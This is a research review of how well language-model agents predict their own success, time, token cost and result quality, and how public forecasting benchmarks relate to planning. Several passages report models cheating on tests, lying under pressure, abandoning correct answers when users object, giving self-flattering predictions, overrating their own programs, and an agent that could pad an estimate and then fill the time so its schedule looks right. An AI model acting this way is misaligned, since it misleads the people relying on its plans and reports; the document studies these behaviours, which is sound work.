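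In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of success after every action on 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, confidence in Claude's work fell. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate observer. The models and tasks also differed, so testing this explanation would require changing only who gives the estimate.

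### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Asking models about effort or ability may be more useful than asking about confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models answer questions from 38 kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and recognising emotions. After each answer, the models rated their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. For most models, a low effort rating or a high ability rating predicted a correct answer better than high confidence did. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average. This probably overstates the gain slightly, because choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results favours ratings that did well partly by chance (the optimizer's curse).

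Ratings of effort predicted success best on tasks that required reasoning, while ratings of confidence and ability often did better on tasks that required recalling facts. Planning a migration involves a lot of reasoning, so asking about effort might work better there. But the model gave these ratings after answering, when they could be based on how much work it had already done.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ran a test in which six models could decline hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 35% of the questions it chose to answer when it first considered its confidence, and on 39% when it first considered the effort needed. The other models' accuracy changed by little more than a percentage point, and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse when it considered effort. An effort rating has no natural conversion into a chance of success, so anyone using it in a plan would need past outcomes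 to learn how often tasks rated 7 succeed.

### Whether the answer is about the model itself

A model could predict its success from special knowledge of itself or from a general idea of what AI systems can do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to separate the two. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as cheating on tests, lying under pressure, discriminating between people and breaking a company's rules. Each evaluation measures how often a model does something in a range of situations. For example, one measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, across a range of exam subjects.

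The researchers asked models to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations. The twelve entries were six small or medium-sized models and three leading models that were each run with and without reasoning. For the key comparison, the researchers replaced "you" with "capable AI agents in general" and kept the information the same.

| Information supplied | Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
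|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | A different model, acting as analyst | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
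| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average, with no question asked | +0.53 |

When models could see the exact questions, asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking about the model itself. The general question did better by 0.03 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.10 better to 0.03 worse. Averaging other models' answers did better still, but that comparison is unfair because averaging cancels some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

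Models may still have some self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the other models' average behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with its own behaviour, though some of that could come from reading the questions well. The leading models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models', although the interval is also consistent with a modest improvement. Training a model further on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour that the model was learning to predict.

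Naming the model did clearly make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact questions. Naming the model also raised its predicted exam scores. In a plan, the same bias would appear as optimism about the model's own work.

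Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Binder's team attributed this to privileged access. A later group of researchers replied that any model best predicts models similar to it, and that a model is most similar to itself. If they are right, a closely related model could estimate a model's chances of success about as well as the model itself could.

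### Why behaviour rates are not plan outcomes

Researchers measure a model's tendency to give in to an objecting user by averaging over many trials in conditions they control. The success of a single migration also depends on the database, the vendor and chance. A model that knows very little about its own tendencies could still recognise a difficult project from its description.

Of the nine evaluations, the one most similar to predicting a plan's success measured accuracy on exam questions by subject. Actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.43 with the model's self-predictions, 0.40 with its answers to the general question, and 0.83 with other models' measured accuracy. Models mostly do badly on the same subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. A model may therefore be able to rank tasks by difficulty without information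 about its own abilities.

To give the right probability, a model's prediction has to reflect its own ability, which a correlation doesn't test. In one of the command-line tasks used by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. In another task, GLM predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen predicted 18% and succeeded once. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, but the second shows that a small model can sometimes correctly predict that it will probably fail.

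Models don't simply favour their own work either. Kaddour and colleagues had two models judge their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both gave GPT's patches the higher chance of success, and GPT had succeeded more often in the main experiment. GPT gave its own patches an average chance of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

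### Forecasting with a poor reference class

Someone who trusts forecasting scores can reasonably reply that the models in these experiments lacked the information they needed. The outside view requires a reference class, a group of similar past cases. A model has read about thousands of elections, but it may have no record of its own attempts at software tasks. On this view, predicting its own success is ordinary forecasting, and a good forecaster would do it well if given that record.

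Some evidence suggests that models predict their success better when given their track record. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, showing models their measured rates raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models their accuracy in each exam subject, and every model repeated the figures exactly. In a harder test, three models had to work out their accuracy from a list of past answers marked right or wrong. GPT-5.5 was off by 1 percentage point on average, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by about 17. When the researchers reversed 30% of the marks, GPT-5.5's average error rose to 28 points. A log in which users had approved faulty work could mislead a model just as badly.

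A poor reference class doesn't obviously explain why agents are overconfident. A new model that relied on training text about older, weaker models should underestimate itself. Yin and colleagues found that several recent models did so on exam questions. Given no history, DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated its accuracy by 68 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by 23, while Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its accuracy by 25. But the coding and command-line agents mostly overestimated their chances. Anyone who blames the reference class would need to explain this difference, perhaps by showing that agents compare their tasks with easier ones or with the work of skilled programmers.

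Giving a model a record of its past results didn't always help, either. The contractors in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues could see their failures and remained overconfident. Blandfort and Pawar found that an outside model made better use of a model's history than the model itself did. Yin and colleagues tested whether results on four questions in a subject helped to predict results on the next four. Records for each subject predicted better than a single overall average in only two of six set-ups. However, if a model gets half the questions in a subject right, its score on four of them has a standard error of 25 percentage points, so longer records might predict much better.

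To predict which project will fail, a model needs a record of its past work and has to connect that record to the details of the new project. Developers can also train an agent on the outcomes of its own attempts, as in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026). In either case, a forecasting score can't show whether the model has a good record of its own work or uses it well.

Researchers could test the reply by collecting 200 of a model's plans and their outcomes. They would show the first 100 plans and outcomes to that model and to a second model with a similar forecasting score, then ask both to estimate how likely each of the other 100 plans was to succeed. If both did clearly better than predicting the average success rate for every plan, poor information would have been much of the problem. If only the second model did, the firm should have one model write the plan and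 another estimate its chances.

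## Estimates of time, cost and results compared with what happened

An agent can correctly predict that it will complete a task and still be badly wrong about how long the work will take, what it will cost or how good the result will be. Researchers can check such estimates only if someone does the work, and in early tests of language models no one did. For example, the 2024 planning-fallacy test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* measured only how much 20 models changed the share of time they allocated to a project after learning about past overruns. It did not use true completion times because the researchers considered that infeasible.

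The test can't be used to distinguish realistic estimates from unrealistic ones without completion times. If a project needs 60% of the available time, a model that allocates 60% from the start has no reason to change its estimate when given information about past overruns, but it would look biased for changing too little. A model that raises its estimate from 20% to 40% would look responsive, even though 40% is still far too low.

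### How long agents expect to take

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko recorded completion times for their 222 tasks, which ranged from exam questions to software projects. Their three agents made the forecasts and did the work in separate sessions, so the agents couldn't treat the forecasts as targets. The work had no time limit, but in another experiment the researchers told the agents how long to work.

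| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual time | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Typical miss, in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Overestimate on balance | about 3 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Compression exponent | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Told how long to work: within 5% of the request | 39% | 63% | 4% |
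| Told how long to work: typical miss | 1.8 times | 1.2 times | 2.9 times |

All three agents had the same median time forecast, although Fable typically took twice as long as Sol. Their forecasts seem to depend more on the task than on how fast each agent works. Fable may have a better record partly because it works slowly enough for its actual times to match the shared forecast.

A preliminary study with older models shows that such a match can be misleading. The agents had to rebuild computer programs and give a time estimate before starting. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both guessed around an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5, and 64% of Opus's estimates were within a factor of 1.5, compared with 1% of GPT-5.5's. But when Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its estimates were as far off as GPT-5.5's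 were on the same tasks.

The compression exponent measures whether estimates grow with the length of the task. It is the slope β in

log(forecast) = α + β × log(actual time) + error

If one task takes ten times as long as another, its forecast will on average be 10^β times as long. The exponent β is 1 if an agent's forecasts are always three times too high, because they still grow in proportion to the actual times, and 0 if the agent gives every task the same forecast. In the preliminary study, β was 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5, so their forecasts for a task that took ten times as long were on average only 1.7 and 1.5 times as long, respectively. In the main study, the same factor was about 8 for Sol and Fable and 13 for Astra.

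The newer agents therefore distinguished long tasks from short ones. Better models and the wider range of tasks may each explain some of the change. Each agent did each task only once, and random variation in a single run flattens the slope, especially when the tasks have similar lengths.

Letting agents examine the task first didn't reliably improve their estimates. In another preliminary study, Sol's time estimates got longer when it could read a program's documentation, and longer still when it could try the program out. More detail about a task may lead a model to include more work in its estimate.

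### Meeting a deadline without predicting one

Astra kept close to requested durations, typically missing by a factor of 1.2, but its forecasts of how long tasks would take missed by a factor of 2.9. These results are compatible because an agent told to work for 20 minutes can check a clock and continue until the time is up, without knowing how long the task takes.

When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for 16 times as much work on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Astra didn't always use the time productively. Of 158 runs with usable records, it spent the final part of 74 rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then went idle. Its longest runs scored higher than its shortest on only 23% of tasks.

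An agent like Astra could therefore make its own schedule look realistic. If it estimates an hour for a job that needs 20 minutes and then treats the hour as an instruction, the plan will appear exactly right. This doesn't always happen. GPT-5.5 gave its estimates just before starting work and still finished in about a quarter of the estimated time. Anyone testing an agent's plans should hide the estimate from the agent that carries them out, or at least check how it used the time.

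### Human durations and machine speed

Overestimates can be even larger for very short tasks. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) compared four models' time estimates with the actual times for 68 requests, such as writing a small program or summarising a text, that took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The two small open models tended to underestimate, with medians of 0.55 and 0.78 times, and their estimates had no clear relation to the actual times. The study's headline figure, an overestimate of 4 to 7 times, therefore applies only to the OpenAI models.

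Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about random pairs, so he chose 26 pairs that were harder to judge, and on these they were right 46–58% of the time. In 11 of the 26, the task that looked harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 was right about only 2 of those 11. He concludes that the models judge duration by apparent complexity.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A model that guesses would get 2 or fewer right about 3% of the time, and at least one of four such models would do so about 12% of the time. The differences could also be too small to matter much to a planner, as with one pair that took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

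Garikaparthi attributes the overestimates to training data that shows how long tasks take people but gives models no information about their own speed. That speed depends on the hardware and on how the provider runs the model, neither of which appears in the prompt. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's results suggest that newer models partly correct for this, since both Fable 5 and Sol gave much longer estimates for a skilled professional than for themselves. However, their estimates implied that they would be no faster than a person on short tasks and roughly ten times faster on long ones. If models adjust human durations too little for short tasks, their overestimates should be largest there. In that preliminary work, forecasts were indeed more accurate for longer tasks.

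Agents can judge their speed better from their own records. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Sol how long a finished run had taken, its answer was typically off by a factor of 1.07, because its session contained timestamps and other clues. Without those clues, it was off by a factor of 5.4. An agent that kept its old logs could look up how long similar tasks took, which is the outside view that people often neglect.

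### Agents that underestimate what they need

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found errors in the opposite direction. The researchers had five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, solve box-pushing puzzles, answer questions by searching for information, fix software and manage a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run, then showed the same model its run up to a certain step and asked how much more it would need to finish. For the first three tasks, the model answered in tokens, the fragments of text that models process and that largely determine their running cost. For the warehouse, it answered in dollars, weeks and storage space. The model could give a range or say that it was impossible to finish within the budget.

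For all 20 combinations of model and setting, the ranges were too low more often than too high. In runs that succeeded, the ranges contained the true figure at most 50% of the time. For the warehouse setting, Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a simple calculation that assumed spending would continue at the same rate. The models usually did better than the calculation for storage space, especially early on, but often did no better for cost.

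The models predicted failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this figure fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Their warnings were still useful, because stopping whenever a model rated the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

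### Why time looks too long and budgets too short

The findings may conflict because the researchers asked for estimates at different times, though a pilot by Lin and colleagues gives some evidence against this. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked before the work began, while Lin and colleagues mostly asked partway through, when visible progress might make the end seem near. In the pilot, which used the puzzles and searches, models estimated their total tokens before taking any action, and most of those estimates were also too low.

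The answer format could also have skewed the results toward underestimates. A model that predicted it would exceed its budget was supposed to answer "impossible" instead of giving a high figure, which would remove some overestimates from the count. The pilot results cast doubt on this explanation too, because the pilot required a single number and most estimates were still too low.

The difference in units is a better explanation. Suppose a task takes 24,000 tokens and the agent writes 80 tokens per second, about the speed Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured for Fable 5.1. Ignoring time spent waiting for tools, the work takes five minutes. If the agent forecasts 18,000 tokens and 15 minutes, it underestimates the amount of work but overestimates the time, because its forecast implies a speed of only 20 tokens per second. Human durations in its training text could easily cause the error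 in speed, since people seldom describe their own work in tokens.

This explanation also fits the warehouse results, where the ranges were too low more often than too high. The warehouse is simulated, so none of its quantities depends on how fast the model writes. The explanation doesn't account for Garikaparthi's two small models, which underestimated their time in seconds. The studies also used different models and tasks, which could account for part of the difference in their results. To test the explanation directly, researchers could ask one agent to estimate both tokens and minutes for the same tasks, then tell it how fast it writes and ask again. If the explanation is right, most of the overestimate in minutes should disappear, but the underestimate in tokens should remain.

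A correction that fixes one estimate in a plan can make another worse if it is applied to both. A manager who learned that an agent's schedules were three times too long might also cut its token budget to a third, when the budget was already too small. A score on resolved forecasting questions does not reveal this problem, because it does not measure errors about the model's speed separately from errors about the amount of work.

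### Pessimistic about time, optimistic about results

The same agent can overestimate both how long its work will take and how good the result will be. In their preliminary studies, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to score their own rebuilt programs from 0 to 100 without seeing the official tests. GPT-5.5, which had expected to take four times longer than it did, overrated its work by about 20 percentage points on average. Sol also tended to overestimate its time, and it gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several programs that actually scored below 50%.

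These errors don't always occur together. Opus 5 also tended to overestimate how long its runs would take, but it usually underrated its programs, typically by more than 10 points. The models rated their programs at the end of the work, so the ratings aren't strictly forecasts, but coding agents are often overconfident about success before they start, too.

An agent that stops too soon would appear to overestimate both the time it needs and the result it will achieve. Suppose it expects to need an hour to pass 95% of the tests, but stops after 30 minutes with half of them failing. If passing 95% would have taken an hour, the original schedule was right and the agent didn't carry it out. Sol behaved somewhat like this, often stopping after about half an hour however complex the program was.

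Stopping early can't explain everything, because giving agents much more time improved their scores on only about a quarter of tasks. But on one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. To judge a schedule fairly, a tester would measure how long the agent takes to deliver the promised result, and separately count the runs that never deliver it.

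### Time estimates for people's work

Plans for human engineers avoid the problem of machine speed, since the training text describes how long work takes humans. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which compared estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. The tasks came from open-source projects' tickets, which are short descriptions of work to be done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each ticket's title and description, while the developers who made the original estimates knew the code and how long similar work had taken.

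| Who made the estimate | Correlation of ranks with actual times | Correlation of logarithms with actual times |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten past tasks and their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude ordered the tasks almost as well as the developers did, despite knowing much less about them. The gap was larger on the logarithmic measure, where Claude's estimates accounted for 21% of the variation in actual times and the developers' for 45%. The developers may have had another advantage, because an estimate written on a ticket can become a target for whoever does the work. Giving Claude ten examples of past tasks made little difference, which suggests that a planner needs either more records or records of more similar work.

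Claude overestimated how long short tasks would take and underestimated long ones, with more overestimates overall. A good forecaster with little information would show the same pattern, so the underestimation of long tasks is less alarming for a six-week migration than it sounds. If a ticket's title doesn't reveal whether a bug will take an hour or a week, the best estimate is somewhere in between, which is too high for the easy bugs and too low for the hard ones.

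If a forecaster's estimates are right on average at every level, on a logarithmic scale, the compression exponent equals the square of the correlation between the logarithms of forecast and actual time. With Claude's correlation of 0.46, such a forecaster would have an exponent of 0.21, so a task that took ten times as long as another would get an estimate only 1.6 times as long. Compression alone is therefore not evidence of bad judgement. A manager needs the reverse comparison, such as how long the typical ticket took among those Claude estimated at eight hours.

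Anthropic also found that Claude's estimates barely changed with the wording of the question. Estimates from different prompts had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 with one another, about twice their correlation with recorded times in the ticket test. A model's estimates can therefore be consistent without being accurate.

A model can also match people's estimates more easily than it can match outcomes. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared a model's time estimates with 34 estimates by staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets was 0.83. That is higher than the developers' 0.67 in Anthropic's test, but nobody had timed the work that METR's staff assessed. People often underestimate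 how long their own tasks will take, and a model that learned to agree with them could repeat the error. The model also read records of finished work, which contain far more information than a plan.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Few studies have followed a plan written by a model through to its outcome. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, came close by having 43 researchers carry out proposals for experiments on language models. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the proposals, and human experts had written the other 19. Each researcher received a random proposal from within their chosen topics and wasn't told who had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then rated the finished projects on much the same scales that reviewers had used for the proposals.

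| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | Model's ideas: before | Model's ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the projects were carried out, reviewers rated the model's ideas above the human ones on all four scales. Afterwards, the model's ideas had lost 1.0 to 2.0 points and scored below the human ones. Their scores fell by significantly more than those of the human ideas on every scale. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the initial ratings of the model's ideas were considerably too high, but it doesn't establish that those ideas were worse than the human ones in the end.

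Expert readers gave these ratings, and the model never stated how well its ideas would work. The fall in ratings therefore measures how far the proposals misled their readers, not how overconfident the model was. The reviewers may have contributed to the fall, because some said they rated a proposal on the assumption that its experiments would succeed, whereas reviewers of the finished projects could see whether they had. But reviewers of the human proposals faced the same uncertainty, and the ratings for the human ideas hardly fell except on the overall scale.

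The study also contains direct evidence of unrealistic costs. Both the model and the human experts were told to propose work that would fit into three months. Six of the model's 24 proposals called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results, and the researchers replaced these judges with automatic checks to save time and money. They made no such change to the human proposals. Much of the early appeal of one of the model's proposals came from the promised native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for lacking human judgement. Leaving out all six projects didn't change the main findings, so excessive cost explains only a small part of the fall.

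Poor execution is a less likely explanation. Researchers spent less time on the model's ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the others, but reviewers judged that the two groups of projects followed the original proposals about equally well and had code of similar quality. The main limits are that all the ideas were about prompting language models and that the model tested is now old. A current model might produce more realistic proposals.

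Early ratings of a proposal were mostly only weakly correlated with its later ones, so the reviewers could hardly tell which ideas would work. Si and colleagues suggest training models on past research results to predict an idea's effectiveness before anyone carries it out. A model that forecasts well could attempt this without special training. Researchers could show it new proposals, ask it to predict the rating each finished project will receive, and compare its accuracy with that of the expert reviewers. Success would be evidence that forecasting skill helps a model judge plans, although the model would be answering a question written for it about somebody else's plan.

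## Comparing models: what forecasting scores track

If forecasting skill helps a model plan, models with better forecasting scores should usually write more realistic plans. Most public scores come from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, and FutureEval, which the forecasting site Metaculus runs. Both tests ask about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have read the answers in training.

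### What the two tests ask

A round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them from public data series, such as interest rates, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. One recent example was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

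Forecasters don't all answer the same questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score that the market's own price earned. A forecaster who scores 0.20 where the market scored 0.25 gets −0.05, which beats a forecaster who scores 0.05 where the market scored 0.01. The institute then adds back the market's average Brier score and converts the total, B, into an index:

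Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

A perfect forecaster has an index of 100, and a B of 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, gives an index of 50.

FutureEval also includes multiple-choice questions and questions that ask for a range of numbers. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 forecasting bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus awards points by comparing the logarithms of the probabilities that forecasters gave the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who is 20 points ahead of a rival gave that outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the rival did.

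### How close the best systems are to the best people

ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) reported that the superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the institute reported that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind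 were between 0.14 and 0.16, so a real difference is more plausible for those systems.

FutureEval has produced a similar result. Metaculus compares the pooled forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap then shrank to 0.26 points (p = 0.935). The professionals still did better as individuals, taking the top four places.

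The leading entries are systems built around models, which makes their scores harder to apply to plans. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. In *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding of this kind improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Some bots also adjust their forecasts statistically or cap extreme probabilities. A user who asks one of those models for a migration plan gets no such scaffolding or adjustments unless someone builds a similar system for plans.

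Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it says that the superforecasters answered their questions only once, in July 2024, and worked mostly alone, although teams usually forecast better. Models now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difference, and it agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment said that developers now know what kinds of data the questions come from and can train for them.

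The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objections are reasonable. The objections matter less for FutureEval, where the professionals answer new questions every season and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. Why some models score better than others is more important here than whether models have exactly matched the best people.

### The price in the prompt

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before forecasts were due. A model can therefore score well by copying that price. Good Judgment cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw.

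In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much forecasters improved on the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. This comparison puts forecasters at a slight disadvantage, because the price on the due date was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. But 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than if they had submitted the older price unchanged. Submitting that price would have earned an index of about 71 in August 2026, when the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. Both beat the market if each is tested alone, and Dominus considers that test fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

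A company preprint, *Beyond Brier* (2026), reached a similar conclusion from 370,972 forecasts. Adding a leading model's forecast to the market price raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by only about 0.1% in relative terms, and this gain did not grow between 2024 and 2026.

Using a good market price well is a skill that would also help a planner, but there is no market on whether a particular firm will finish moving its billing software in six weeks. When the institute ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, their median index was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. These models also couldn't look up news, so 51.5 probably understates what a model with a search tool can do. FutureEval's bots, which usually search, are a better guide to how models forecast without a price in the prompt.

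### How much of this resembles planning

Hardly any questions in either test are ones that someone making a plan would have to answer. The questions that ForecastBench generates from data are about whether a number will rise or fall, and many of its market questions are about sport, weather or politics. About half of the market questions had a price of at most 5% or at least 95%, so traders considered them almost settled.

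The forecasting questions closest to planning are about whether an organisation will do something by a deadline. One question in the spring FutureEval tournament was whether OpenAI would file for a stock listing before 15 March 2026. The answer depends on how long lawyers and regulators take, but also on whether the company wants to file at all, which a plan assumes is already decided.

Numerical questions also resemble estimates of time and cost, because a forecaster has to give a range of possible values. In spring 2026, the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on 21 numerical questions but lost by 2.5 points on 63 yes-or-no questions. With so few questions, the difference could easily be luck.

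In the instructions for its own bots, Metaculus tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for news questions, but a plan is an attempt to change the status quo. Metaculus also asks the model for a short scenario in which the answer turns out to be no. That request might improve a model's forecasts, but the same model might leave out the failure scenario when a user asks only for a plan.

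Plans also depend on conditional forecasts, such as the chance of finishing on time if the firm hires a consultant. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

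Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose firms mostly hire consultants for migrations that are already in trouble. Projects with consultants would then finish late more often, even if every consultant saved time. A forecaster should give those projects a lower chance of finishing on time, but a planner needs to know what hiring the consultant would change. The institute is trying to test forecasts of a decision's effects with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

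A planner also has to decide which questions matter. In trial runs, Good Judgment found that models wrote forecasting questions that had ambiguous criteria or relied on data that didn't exist. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, generated questions automatically, filtered out most of the bad ones and estimated that 96% of the rest were clear and could be checked. But a model that can write clear questions about world events may still leave out one that a plan depends on, such as who must approve the migration.

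Researchers could make the existing scores more relevant with little extra work by scoring models only on past questions about whether someone would finish a stated piece of work by a certain date. These scores would be noisier because they would rest on fewer questions, but they would at least measure forecasts about schedules.

But choosing questions on the right subject may not be enough. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets about subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. Each dataset was a table, and each task was to predict one column from the others. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUROC, a measure of discrimination, was between datasets. The other 81% was between tasks that used the same table. A model could predict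 one fact about a group of patients very well and another no better than chance.

Some columns are harder to predict than others. When the researchers divided each result by that of a conventional statistical model trained on the data, the share of variation that lay between datasets rose to 53%, so GPT-4o-mini was better at some subjects than others. But a manager cares about the accuracy of the estimate itself, and a good estimate on one task did little to predict how accurate the next one would be.

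The errors also changed direction between tasks, with nearly all of a model's probabilities too high on some tasks and too low on others. A correction that a firm based on a model's forecasts of company filings could therefore make the model's estimates for migrations worse.

### Whether the score measures general ability

A model could do well at both forecasting and planning just because it is good at most things. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that Brier scores follow general ability. Across chat models answering the knowledge test MMLU, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

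A simple example shows why. The Brier score here compares a model's confidence in its answer with whether the answer was right.

| Model | Correct answers | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and calibrated | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Accurate but overconfident | 90% | 99% | 9 points | 0.10 |
| Less accurate but calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |

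The overconfident model scores far better than the less accurate one, although only the less accurate one is well calibrated. When models differ widely in accuracy, their Brier scores mostly reflect that difference.

The 2024 result covers exam questions and models that are now old. On real forecasts, scores still seem to be related to general ability, but less strongly. FutureSearch found that stronger models had better (lower) Brier scores on its generated questions, from 0.179 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro. In Paleka and colleagues' consistency experiments, forecasting scores were only moderately correlated with MMLU results. Metaculus concluded that in the first four seasons of its tournament, a bot's score depended mainly on whether it used one of the newest leading models.

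When models are similarly accurate, calibration can affect their forecasting scores much more than accuracy does. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. Their accuracy ranged only from 64% to 69%, but their Brier scores ranged from 0.227 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.433 for GPT-5.2. Ranking the models by Brier score gave the same order as ranking them by calibration error.

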